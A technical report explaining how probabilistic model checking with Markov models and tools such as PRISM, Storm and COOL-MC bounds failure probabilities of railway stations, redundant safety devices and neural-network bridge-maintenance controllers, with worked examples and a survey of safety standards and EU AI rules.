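# Verifying the Reliability of Learned Controllers in Critical Infrastructure with Markov Models

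## Markov models, reliability bounds and learned controllers

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system is to fail, or to behave in some other specified way, from a mathematical model of its random behaviour. An engineer describes the system as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them, and writes a requirement such as "the station fails within a year with probability below 1%" in a formal language. A program then analyses the entire model numerically and returns the probability, or a yes or no answer to whether the requirement is met. The result has no sampling error because it does not come from test runs, but it will be wrong if the model's failure probabilities are wrong.

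The first algorithms for probabilistic model checking date from the 1980s, when the main aim was to prove randomised programs correct. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes the method's later use in communication protocols, hardware and safety-critical systems, with examples including airbags, railway infrastructure, satellites and an industrial control system of more than 100 components. The method can also help safety engineers assess safety integrity levels, the bands of permitted failure probability or rate that technical standards set.

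When people write a controller's logic by hand, that logic becomes part of the Markov model. A learned controller has no such readable logic because its rule for acting comes from training. Researchers have proposed learned controllers for bridge maintenance, power grids and water systems, and some have tried to calculate failure probabilities in the same way. Most published cases are demonstrations on models, so their results apply to those models rather than to equipment in service.

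The usual training method is reinforcement learning. The controller acts in a simulator and receives a numerical reward after each action, and an algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. In modern versions, a neural network computes the action from the current state, and training changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

Training increases the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A rare failure barely changes this expected value, so a controller can collect nearly all the available reward and still fail more often than the operator of a pumping station would accept. For this reason, Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, and others in this literature check the trained controller separately.

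### Chains, decisions and policies

A Markov chain consists of a set of states, an initial state and, for every pair of states s and s′, a fixed probability P(s, s′) that the system is in s′ one step after it was in s. The probabilities out of each state add up to 1. They depend only on the current state, so the route by which the system arrived there makes no difference. A step can stand for a day, a year or a tenth of a second. (In a continuous-time Markov chain, transitions instead occur at constant rates, such as failures per hour.)

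The probability of a path through the chain is the product of the transition probabilities along it. The reachability probability of a set of states is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that end on first entering the set. If the number of steps is limited, the sum includes only paths that reach the set within that limit. Most reliability questions take this form, with the failed states as the set to reach.

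A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds choices to a Markov chain. In each state s, a controller picks an available action a, which determines the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to each state s′. In this report the choices belong to the controller, but Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, also use them to represent an environment of unknown behaviour or parts of a system not yet specified.

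A controller's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. In general, a policy may depend on the entire history of states and actions, and it may randomise. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same situation. A neural policy is computed by a neural network. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines how the MDP evolves, and the result is called the induced Markov chain of the MDP under that policy. The failure probability of the controlled system is a reachability probability in this chain.

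### A station with two pumps

In a simple example, a pumping station's state is the number of working pumps (two, one or none), and having none is total failure. Each step is one day. While both pumps work, the controller has nothing to decide, and on a given day one pump fails with probability 0.02. While one pump works, the controller has two actions. "Repair" restores the failed pump with probability 0.5, ends in total failure with probability 0.01 and changes nothing with probability 0.49. "Run on" ends in total failure with probability 0.05 and changes nothing with probability 0.95. The model treats total failure as final.

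Requirements on such a model need a precise language, and the standard one is probabilistic computation tree logic, PCTL, which Hansson and Jonsson proposed for Markov chains in 1994. Here is a PCTL formula in the notation of PRISM, a model checker whose development the University of Oxford leads:

`P<0.02 [ F<=2 "total_failure" ]`

In words: the probability that the station reaches total failure within two days is less than 0.02. The letter F stands for "at some point in the future", and the number after it is the step limit. A formula can also constrain what happens on the way:

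`P>=0.95 [ "one_working" U<=7 "both_working" ]`

The formula requires a probability of at least 0.95 that both pumps are working again within seven days and that one pump keeps working until then. U stands for "until". If a station starts with one working pump and always repairs the other, the probability is about 0.974, so the requirement holds. If it always keeps running without repair, the probability is zero.

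Such a formula is either true or false of a Markov chain, but in an MDP its truth can depend on the policy, and PRISM's convention is to count a bound as true only if it holds for all policies. Both formulas above are therefore false of the station until the controller's policy is specified. PRISM can also compute probabilities, using `P=?` for a chain and `Pmin=?` or `Pmax=?` for the smallest or largest probability that any policy can produce in an MDP.

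The other model checker that recurs in work on learned controllers is Storm. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, divide its use into three steps: building the model, checking the property, and extracting diagnostic information such as the best policy. The user rarely types in a table of transitions. In the PRISM language, which Storm also reads, the repair action takes one line:

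`[repair] pumps=1 -> 0.5:(pumps'=2) + 0.01:(pumps'=0) + 0.49:(pumps'=1);`

The program expands lines like this into the full list of states and transitions, and then solves a system of equations over that list.

### The backward calculation

Value iteration is the preferred solution method in most tools because it scales well in practice, according to *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026). The method works backwards from the deadline. With no days left, the probability of total failure is 1 if the station has already failed and 0 otherwise. For each additional day, a state's value is the average of its successor states' values from the previous round, weighted by the transition probabilities.

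Take the policy that always repairs, with one pump working and one day left:

0.5 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.49 × 0 = 0.01

With two days left, the 0.49 chance that nothing changes now leads to a state with a value of 0.01. The 0.5 chance of restoring the other pump still contributes nothing, since a station with two working pumps cannot lose both in the one day that remains:

0.5 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0149

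For the policy that always runs on, the two rounds give 0.05 and then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975.

| Days left | Always repair: start with two | Always repair: start with one | Always run on: start with two | Always run on: start with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.0149 | 0.001 | 0.0975 |

Two rounds give the two-day probability exactly, and thirty rounds would give the thirty-day probability. Nothing in the method requires a policy in advance, either. Let V be the value of a state and k the number of days left. The general rule is

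Vₖ(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over all successor states s′, and V is always 1 in the failed state. Taking the maximum in each round gives the worst any controller can do, and taking the minimum gives the best. With one pump and one day left the larger of 0.01 and 0.05 is 0.05. With two days left, repairing now and then facing that worst last day gives 0.01 + 0.49 × 0.05 = 0.0345, and running on gives 0.0975, so the maximum is 0.0975. The same steps with the minimum give 0.0149.

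Without a deadline, the iteration only approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the probability of failure. For a pump station with one pump under "always repair", the successive values are 0.01, 0.0149, 0.0174, 0.0188 and 0.0196. A program that stopped once a round changed the values by less than 0.001 would return about 2%. The correct answer is 100%, because every day carries some risk and the station therefore fails eventually under any policy, after 2,600 days on average if it always repairs and after 20 if it always runs on. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes a known remedy, which is to run a second iteration downwards from 1 alongside the first. The true value lies between the two, so the gap between them shows how far the calculation still has to go. In some models the upper values stop falling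 before they reach the true value, unless the program first deals with groups of states in which the system can circulate forever. Because every station eventually fails, reliability requirements for infrastructure nearly always need a time limit.

### Why the two values bound every controller

The figures 0.0149 and 0.0975 came from two very simple policies, but they bound the two-day failure probability of any controller that chooses between these two actions, including a large neural network that remembers the past year.

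The reason lies in the last day. If one pump is working then, the controller repairs, with a failure probability of 0.01, or runs on, with 0.05, or tosses a coin, which gives something in between. Its memory may influence which of these it does. Memory cannot influence the figures themselves, because in an MDP the next state depends only on the current state and the action. So whatever happened before, the last day's risk lies between 0.01 and 0.05. The same reasoning then applies one day earlier. For a start with one pump there are only four plans without coin tosses:

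- repair on both days: 0.0149
- repair, then run on: 0.0345
- run on, then repair: 0.0595
- run on both days: 0.0975

A controller that randomises gets a weighted average of these four numbers, and no average can leave the range.

The argument works for any finite MDP. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) cites a stronger, classical result for reachability without a deadline. Some memoryless, deterministic policy attains the maximum probability, another attains the minimum, and a program can compute both values in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. With a deadline, the best action may depend on how many steps remain. Value iteration handles this by choosing the action again in each round. At the pump station, repair carries the lower risk at every horizon, so the best action doesn't depend on the time remaining.

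The bounds hold for controllers with cameras, memory or changing weights only if the modelled probabilities remain correct given the state and the action. Suppose the controller has a vibration sensor that identifies the days on which the remaining pump would break down, and the model leaves vibration out. The controller could then keep running on the good days, repair on the bad ones, and fail less often than the supposed minimum. A badly trained controller with the same sensor could fail more often than the supposed maximum.

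### Why such a bound is seldom enough

A bound that holds for every policy is attractive because nobody has to inspect the network. If even the maximum failure probability satisfies the requirement, any controller will do. The minimum can be used to identify requirements that no controller can meet. With these pumps, the minimum two-day failure probability is 0.0149, so if the operator requires a value below 1%, further training will not help.

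Usually the requirement falls between the two values, and then the bounds don't show whether a given controller meets it. The gap also tends to widen with time. Over thirty days, starting with one pump, the station fails with probability 0.029 if it always repairs and 0.785 if it always runs on. An operator who can tolerate 5% learns only that some controllers are acceptable and others are not. The maximum comes from a controller that always takes the most harmful action available (Forejt and colleagues call a policy an "adversary"), and a trained controller is unlikely to be that bad.

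Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, quantified the difference for small computer games, not for infrastructure. In a road-crossing game, their trained policy reached the far side with probability 0.7, while the policy-independent bound was 1.0. In a grid world with moving obstacles, the policy collided within 100 steps with probability 0.84, and the bound was again 1.0. Neither bound gives any information about the trained policy. One should also expect a bound at or near 1.0 wherever the action set includes a reckless action and the horizon is long enough.

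### Policies that randomise

A tighter figure requires the induced chain of the actual policy. Many reinforcement learning methods produce policies that do not name a single action but give each action a probability, and these still yield a Markov chain. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

P(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′),

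where the sum runs over the actions. Suppose a network at the pump station repairs with probability 0.9 and runs on with probability 0.1. With one pump working, the station regains the other with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. It fails with probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.014, and stays as it is with probability 0.9 × 0.49 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.536. The three numbers add up to 1, as they must, and the backward calculation goes through as before: 0.014 + 0.536 × 0.014 gives a two-day failure probability of about 0.0215.

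Keeping only the most likely action in each state simplifies such a policy but can understate its risk. It turns the network above into "always repair" and understates the risk by almost a third. Gross and Spieker found a much larger discrepancy in a wall-climbing game, where the simplified policy hit a falling object with probability 0 and the original randomised policy did so with probability 1. The property had no time limit, so presumably even a small chance of a wrong move at each step accumulated to certainty. The chain for the randomised policy had 40,960 states instead of 8,192, and the calculation took about 22 minutes instead of two and a half. Where a controller randomises in operation, there seems to be no good reason to verify the simplified version.

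### When a learned policy gives a chain that a program can check

A program can build the induced chain by starting from the initial state, querying the network for its action, adding the possible next states and repeating this for each new state until no more turn up. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in an earlier paper also titled *COOL-MC*, built a tool that connects trained networks to Storm in this way. It uses the network as a lookup table, so the number of layers and neurons does not limit the method. The pump station has only one state that requires a decision, so a deterministic, memoryless network of any size either always repairs, with a two-day failure probability of 0.0149, or always runs on, with a probability of 0.0975.

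This gives an exact result, up to numerical precision and relative to the model, under six conditions.

1. The controller sees the modelled state. If it sees a sensor reading instead, the same state can lead to different actions. Suppose a network that would always repair receives a false "both working" signal on 10% of days. If the errors are independent from day to day, they act like the coin toss above and the failure probability is again 0.0215. If the sensor instead sticks for both days, the figure is 0.0232, and a chain over the three pump states cannot represent this. Controllers with imperfect observations call for a partially observable MDP.

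2. It keeps no memory. A controller that runs on for one day and repairs on the next takes different actions in the same state, so the state alone no longer determines what follows. Strictly, a finite memory would be manageable, because one can make the memory part of the state, as Forejt and colleagues show. The memory of a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of real numbers from step to step, does not fit into such a scheme without further work.

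3. Its weights are fixed. A controller that goes on learning in operation has a new policy after each update, and the chain that someone checked last week describes a controller that no longer exists.

4. The model is finite. Water levels, speeds and voltages vary continuously, and the engineer must first group them into finitely many states. Gross lists discrete states and discrete actions among the requirements of the *COOL-MC* approach, next to memoryless policies.

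5. The transition probabilities are known. The pump station's 0.01 and 0.05 are inventions for the sake of the example. In practice such figures come from maintenance records or expert judgement, and if the data only narrow them down to a range, the appropriate model is an interval MDP.

6. The model is small enough. Ten pumps with five grades of wear each have 5¹⁰ states, nearly ten million, and twenty such pumps have about 95 trillion. A fixed policy helps, since the program needs only the states that the controller can actually reach, though with random wear these may still be most of them.

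The sixth condition may restrict learned controllers more than the history of the field suggests. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol that handled chains with more than 10¹⁰ states. It relied on symbolic methods, which store a regular model in compressed form without listing its states one by one. A neural policy has no obvious regularity of this kind, and a program that must query the network for its action in every reachable state has to visit those states individually.

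## Railway stations: reliability of equipment with fixed control logic

The control logic at a railway station is written by people and does not change through training, so the difficulties with memory and shifting weights do not arise. The interlocking, the system that governs switches and signals, clears a train to move only when every element on its route works and is in the right position. The engineer still needs credible failure rates and a model of manageable size. The railway work that Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite covers four stations in western Germany.

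*DFT modeling approach for operational risk assessment of railway infrastructure* (Weik, Volk and colleagues, 2022) calculates how long each station can run before equipment failures leave a train without a route. The model assumes that the signalling keeps trains safe whatever breaks, so trains at a "failed" station are stuck or diverted but do not collide.

### From track plan to fault tree

A fault tree breaks a system's failure down into combinations of component failures. Each basic event at the bottom of the tree is one component failing in one way. Gates combine these events. An OR gate fails as soon as any input fails, and an AND gate fails only when all its inputs have failed. The tree for a station has four layers.

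- The station fails if at least one type of train has no route left (OR).
- A type of train has no route left when all its permitted routes have failed (AND).
- A route fails if its path into the station or its path out of it fails (OR).
- A path fails if any element on it fails in the direction the train needs (OR).

These gates represent the control logic in the model. Railways restrict access to the real interlocking tables, so Weik and colleagues approximated the permitted routes from the track plan. In the tree, a train counts as served whenever one of its listed routes still works. This assumes a dispatcher who always finds that route. Since the model's failure rates do not depend on how often a switch moves, a learned dispatcher with the same list of routes could at best equal this result.

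The published calculations cover switches, slip switches (which combine two switches in one crossing of tracks) and plain crossings. A failed switch can still be partly usable. For example, if its motor breaks while the blades point to the main track, trains for that track can still pass. An ordinary fault tree cannot represent that a switch stuck in one position is not also stuck in the other, so Weik and colleagues used dynamic fault trees, which have additional gates for the order of failures and for mutually exclusive failures.

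The failure rates come from records of the British network, in five categories:

| Cause | Failures per switch per day |
|---|---|
| Moving the blades | 0.000498 |
| Detecting their position | 0.000232 |
| Control and power | 0.000226 |
| Rails and track bed | 0.000146 |
| Locking the blades | 0.000128 |

Together they amount to 0.00123 per day, or one failure in a little over two years. Because there is no consistent data on traffic load, the model divides faults that affect only one position equally between the two, although blades probably jam more often when they move to the less used position.

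### From fault tree to continuous-time Markov chain

In a continuous-time Markov chain, each transition from a state s to a state s′ has a rate R(s, s′). The exit rate E(s) is the sum of the rates out of s. The system stays in s for an exponentially distributed time with mean 1/E(s), then moves to s′ with probability R(s, s′)/E(s). If two switches each fail at a rate of 0.00123 per day, the first failure comes after 407 days on average and is equally likely to occur in either switch.

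A Markov model with constant failure rates describes wear poorly, because it treats a switch that has worked for ten years as just as likely to fail tomorrow as a new one. An engineer can represent ageing by adding states for grades of wear, but this makes the chain larger.

Storm builds the chain from the tree, starting with the state in which everything works. For each basic event that can still happen, it uses the gates to work out what else fails as a consequence, creates the resulting state, and adds a transition to it with the event's rate. It then does the same from each new state. The detailed tree for Aachen has 464 basic events, so there could in principle be 2⁴⁶⁴ combinations of working and failed parts. Storm avoids most of them by merging events with the same consequences, exploiting symmetry and ignoring failures that no longer make a difference.

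The backward calculation for discrete steps carries over by a standard device called uniformisation. Choose a rate q at least as large as every exit rate. Let the chain take steps at random moments, q per day on average, moving from s to s′ with probability R(s, s′)/q and otherwise staying put. The number of steps in t days then follows a Poisson distribution with mean qt, and the probability of failure by day t is

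Σ e^(−qt) · (qt)ᵏ / k! · pₖ,

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2, … and pₖ is the probability of failure within k steps.

One of the published results can be checked by hand. If each train at Aachen may use only its scheduled route and any fault disables the entire switch, the first fault leaves some train without its route. The chain therefore has two states, working and failed. With 54 switches and crossings, the mean time to failure is 15.04 days, so the probability of failure within 90 days is 1 − e^(−90/15.04) = 0.997, which matches Storm's result.

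### Results for four stations

Weik and colleagues chose 90 days as a typical maintenance interval. These are their results for the detailed switch model, first with scheduled routes only and then with up to five routes for each type of train:

| Station | Scheduled route: failure within 90 days | Scheduled route: mean days to failure | Five routes: failure within 90 days | Five routes: mean days to failure | Five routes: states in the chain |
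|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aachen | 0.996 | 16.4 | at most 0.784 | at least 57.1 | 1,174,596 |
| Herzogenrath | 0.826 | 51.5 | 0.495 | 127.7 | 13,801 |
| Mönchengladbach | 0.991 | 19.0 | at most 0.692 | at least 72.4 | 5,912,302 |
| Wuppertal | 0.953 | 29.5 | 0.612 | 89.6 | 145,925 |

Alternative routes at least triple the mean time to failure at every station except Herzogenrath. Two single-track lines end there, and a train on a single-track line cannot avoid the outermost switch.

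The full Markov chains for Aachen and Mönchengladbach did not fit into 32 gigabytes of memory, so Weik and colleagues followed at most four failures in a row and counted everything beyond that as a failed station. This can only overestimate the failure probability, so the result is a valid upper bound. For Wuppertal, where they could run both versions, the simplification raised the probability only from 0.612 to 0.617. Building Mönchengladbach's nearly six million states took eight minutes, and the two calculations on them took 15 seconds.

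The model's level of detail had a far larger effect. In the coarse model, where any fault in a switch disables it completely, Herzogenrath station fails within 90 days with probability 0.704, even when trains may use alternative routes. The detailed model gives a probability of 0.495 for the same tracks and equipment.

The same chains can be used to identify the switches that matter most by computing each element's Birnbaum index, roughly the difference between the station's failure probability when that element has failed and when it works. Switches at the ends of a station score highest, because many parallel tracks run through the middle but few lead in and out. Some branches have a negative score, meaning that their failure makes the station more reliable. This happens because no train uses these branches, and a switch stuck in the useful position can no longer jam in the wrong one. The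 index requires a separate chain for each element, and the computation for Mönchengladbach took more than three days.

None of these models includes repair. This matters little for the scheduled routes, where the first fault is nearly always enough to make the station fail. With five routes, a station usually fails through a combination of faults, and a crew that fixed the first within a day or two would prevent most of these combinations, so the last columns probably overstate the risk considerably. The model also understates the risk in one respect, because it treats faults in different switches as independent. According to an analysis that Weik and colleagues cite, obstructed blades cause almost 80% of switch failures. Snow and ice are among the causes of obstruction, and snow falls on all of a station's switches at the same time.

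These are research calculations on models, and Weik and colleagues consider them mainly useful for comparing layouts and equipment. Storm's *DFT Modelling Approach for Operational Risk Assessment of Railway Infrastructure* offers the anonymised fault trees for download, so anyone can repeat the computation. The underlying track and timetable data remain confidential.

### Two channels that fail together

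A safety device with only two identical channels, either of which can do the job alone, shows how much repair and independence matter. Each channel fails at a rate λ of 0.0001 per hour, or once in 10,000 hours on average. Repairs occur at a rate μ of 0.1 per hour, so each takes ten hours on average.

The chain has three states. From two working channels it moves to one at rate 2λ. From one it returns to two at rate μ or drops to none at rate λ. Let T₂ and T₁ be the mean times to system failure from two working channels and from one:

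T₂ = 1/(2λ) + T₁

T₁ = 1/(λ + μ) + μ/(λ + μ) · T₂

In the first line the system waits for one channel to fail and then continues from there. In the second it waits for whichever comes first, repair or failure, and after a repair it is back at the start. Solving the two equations gives

T₂ = (3λ + μ)/(2λ²) ≈ 5,015,000 hours,

or about 570 years, from parts that last little more than a year each.

Common-cause failures disable both channels at once. A flood, a power surge or a technician who makes the same mistake on both channels could cause one. If 5% of each channel's failures are of this kind, the chain has a direct transition from two working channels to none, at rate 0.05λ, and the rate from two to one falls to 2 × 0.95λ. The mean time until both channels have failed is then about 193,000 hours, or 22 years.

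A shared cause behind one failure in twenty shortens the expected life by a factor of 26. The direct transition to failure, at 0.000005 per hour, would alone end the system after 200,000 hours on average, so the other rates in the model have little effect. Repairs ten times as fast would raise the mean life of independent channels to 50 million hours, but with shared failures it would rise only from 193,000 to 199,000 hours. Even if only 1% of failures have a shared cause, the mean life is no more than about 840,000 hours. An analyst who assumes independence without evidence has in effect assumed most of the result, and the precision of model checking does not correct for this.

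Redundancy is a natural idea for learned controllers too, but the assumption that copies fail independently is especially weak for them. Given the same input, two copies of the same deterministic network will make the same mistake at the same moment, so the second copy gives no protection against such mistakes. Networks trained separately may do better, although training on the same data could well make them fail on the same inputs.

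### Very small probabilities

Safety calculations often concern events with probabilities of one in a million or less. Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out that these analyses can require a lot of computation, and that the tools offer several methods that trade accuracy against computing time. A poorly chosen stopping rule can make the answer wrong by several orders of magnitude.

Suppose a device fails in any given hour with probability 2 × 10⁻⁷, about the rate of the two independent channels, and the operator retires it in any given hour with probability 10⁻⁵, which means after eleven years on average. The probability that it fails before retirement is

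2 × 10⁻⁷ / (2 × 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁵) ≈ 0.0196,

or roughly 2%. Ordinary value iteration starts from 0 and computes, in each round,

new value = 2 × 10⁻⁷ + (1 − 1.02 × 10⁻⁵) × old value.

The first round gives 0.0000002. A program that stops when a round changes the value by less than 10⁻⁶ therefore stops immediately and reports a probability almost 100,000 times too small. A relative rule, which stops when a round changes the value by less than a millionth of itself, is much more accurate. It runs for about 237,000 rounds and returns 0.0179, but this is still 9% too low, and the program doesn't warn of the error.

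Interval iteration fixes this by running a second sequence downwards from 1, so that the two sequences bracket the true value. After one round the bracket extends from 0.0000002 to 0.99999, which is plainly too wide to use as a result. After 237,000 rounds it extends from 0.018 to 0.107. The program stops when the bracket is as narrow as the user requires, and a width of 10⁻⁶ takes about 1.35 million rounds here.

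Before the first round, the program finds all states from which failure is impossible and sets their values to 0. Otherwise, an upper sequence that starts from 1 would remain at 1 for a retired device, because the device stays retired and its value in each round equals its value in the round before. In an MDP, groups of working states in which the system can circulate for ever cause the same problem, so the program merges each group into a single state and keeps only the actions that lead out of it.

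The 90-day figures for the stations avoid this problem because the deadline lets the program calculate in advance how many terms of the Poisson sum it needs for a given accuracy.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. For a function called on at most once a year, the level limits the average probability that it fails when needed. For a function used more often or continuously, the level limits the hourly rate of dangerous failures. Each level covers a range of values that includes the lower limit but not the upper one.

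| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

If every failure of the two-channel device is dangerous and the channels fail independently, the dangerous failure rate is 1/5,015,000, or 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band. If 5% of channel failures affect both channels, the rate rises to 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and the device drops to SIL 1. SIL 4 requires a rate below one dangerous failure in 11,000 years of operation, so operating experience cannot confirm that a device meets it, and even simulation needs a very large number of runs.

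The calculated figures cover random hardware failures, such as a relay burning out. For design faults, including software faults, IEC 61508 prescribes development and testing methods rather than a failure rate, and these methods become stricter with each higher safety integrity level (SIL). A wrong output from a neural network counts as a design fault, since nothing has broken and the same input would produce the same error again. A Markov model can still give a failure rate for the controlled system, because the situations that trigger the error occur at random, but that rate alone is not enough to assign the network a SIL.

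### Standards and law for learned components

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) was the first step towards filling this gap. As a technical report, it describes methods and risk factors but imposes no requirements. Its scope covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions for equipment that AI controls, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions.

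Conventional protection around a learned controller is the easiest of these to reconcile with the SIL bands. Suppose a learned pump controller drives the pressure past its safe limit once every two years, and a separate relief system fails on one demand in a thousand. Dangerous overpressure occurs 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years on average. Only the relief system needs a SIL. For the controller, the engineer just has to bound how often it creates a demand, which is a far less extreme number to verify. This calculation assumes that the two systems fail independently, which is not true if both read the same faulty pressure sensor.

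A planned technical specification in three parts, TS 22440, is to set requirements and provide guidance and examples of application. The committee registered the part containing the requirements, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, as a project on 6 May 2024. The German standards institute began a project for its own edition on 26 February 2025, according to DIN's entry *Artificial intelligence*. The specification is meant to be used alongside existing functional safety standards, so it would supplement IEC 61508 rather than replace it.

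The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, in road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Their providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and logs, enable human oversight, and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act sets no maximum failure probability. A bound on this probability from model checking could support the technical documentation, but these duties do not require one.

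The duties do not apply to critical infrastructure until 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 because standards, guidance and national authorities were late. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software used only for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation or convenience, no longer counts unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A learned controller that saves electricity at a pumping station may therefore fall outside the rules, unless its malfunction could burst a main.

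Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, lists the directive on rail interoperability among the laws that the Act amends. Only a few articles of the Act apply directly to products covered by this group of laws. Sectoral legislation is to apply the technical requirements to these products, but the European Union gives no date beyond "in due course".

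The Omnibus also confirms a grace period for older systems. If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a given type and model into service before the duties begin, further units of the same design need not comply. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. The recital does not cover retraining, so it is unclear whether a controller with the same architecture but new weights counts as the same design.

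## Bridge maintenance: checking a neural policy state by state

A road authority decides every year which bridges to repair, and the effects of a bad decision may take a decade to appear. In a study from March 2026, Gross has a neural network make this decision and then computes how likely a bridge is to fail under the network's policy. Unlike the railway engineers' control logic, a trained network can't be written into a fault tree, so a program has to query it in every state its decisions can lead to. The study meets all six conditions for an exact result, largely because Gross built the model to meet them.

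### Three bridges and one budget

The model covers three bridges over the same river for 20 years, in one-year steps. A state consists of seven numbers: the condition of each bridge, the money left, the year within the current four-year budget cycle, the year overall, and a flag marking the very first step. Conditions follow the US National Bridge Inventory scale, from 9 (excellent) down to 0 (failed). A grade of 4 or below counts as poor, and 2 or below as critical. Each bridge starts in grade 7, 8 or 9 with equal probability. The model stops when a bridge fails or after 20 years.

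For each bridge, the controller can do nothing (cost 0), carry out minor maintenance (1) or major maintenance (2), or replace the bridge (4). Three bridges give 4³ = 64 combinations. The budget of 10 units per four-year cycle rules out only replacing all three bridges at once, which costs 12, so 63 joint actions remain. If the network selects a combination that exceeds the remaining budget, the simulator substitutes the first affordable one in its list, which is to do nothing on all three bridges.

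A bridge without maintenance loses at most one grade a year, and the worse its condition, the more likely the loss. The bridges wear independently of one another. For grades 4 to 7, the probabilities come from an earlier study of stay cables, and Gross made up the rest. Since a failing bridge has to pass through grades 3, 2 and 1, the computed failure probability depends directly on invented figures. (Where operating records exist, they can narrow such figures down to intervals, as in the wind-power case.)

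Gross trained the network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. The network has four hidden layers of 512 units, which makes about 820,000 weights, and it trained on 10,000 simulated runs of up to 20 years. Each year without a failure earns a reward of

1 − c/12,

where c is the money spent that year. A year in which the controller spends 4 units therefore earns 0.67, and after a failure there is no further reward.

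### Building the chain from the network's choices

COOL-MC, which connects trained networks to Storm, starts from the initial state and builds the induced chain one state at a time. It feeds the state's seven numbers into the network, looks up the selected action in the PRISM model and adds the possible next states with their probabilities. It does not expand states where the question is already settled, for example because a bridge has failed. When no unexplored states are left, it passes the chain to Storm.

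Suppose the bridges start in grades 8, 7 and 9, and the network selects minor maintenance for the first two and major maintenance for the third. This costs 4 units. The program adds the states that can follow, each with 6 units of money left and the year advanced by one. It never expands the other 62 actions.

Because COOL-MC uses only the network's output, a larger network takes longer to answer each query but does not need more queries. The bridges require at most 27,856 queries, and the entire calculation took 51 seconds. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extends this approach to language models used as policies, including one with 7 billion weights. The program describes each state in a text prompt and extracts an action from the answer. The same prompt must always produce the same answer, so the researchers fixed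 the random seeds. The tasks were small games and a toy stock market, and the language models mostly did worse than networks trained for those tasks.

The number of states and transitions limits the method. If every variable could take every value independently, the bridge model would have about 1.85 million states. Many combinations are impossible, since the overall year determines the year within the budget cycle, and 156,579 states remain. These have 50.9 million transitions, because each state has dozens of actions with several outcomes each. The chain under the trained network has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, which are reductions by factors of 5.6 and 224.

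Most scalable tools for checking neural controllers test only whether the network selects an unsafe action in a given state or in a small region around it, and leave out what happens afterwards. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) calls this step-wise verification. It suits a robot that must not drive forward when a wall is close, but it is hard to apply to bridges because no single maintenance decision is the unsafe one. Leaving a bridge in grade 6 alone is harmless for one year but may not be for ten.

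Counting good decisions also doesn't help much. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) describes a small network for a simulated taxi that must complete two jobs and never carry a passenger when fuel is low. The network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states, yet it met the requirement with probability 1 because its mistakes were in states the taxi never entered. A correction raised the share of optimal actions to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0, evidently because one of the remaining mistakes was in a state on the taxi's route.

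### Results for the trained network

These are Gross's results for the 20-year period:

| Event | Probability | States in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| A bridge fails | 3.55% | 27,856 |
| A bridge becomes critical (grade 2 or below) | 11.9% | 13,766 |
| A bridge becomes poor | 36.2% | 5,174 |
| The budget reaches zero | 0.0001% | 27,033 |

The chains differ in size because the program stops at every state where the event has already happened. The formula for failure has no time limit, but the model ends after 20 years, so the backward calculation finishes after a fixed number of rounds and cannot stop too early.

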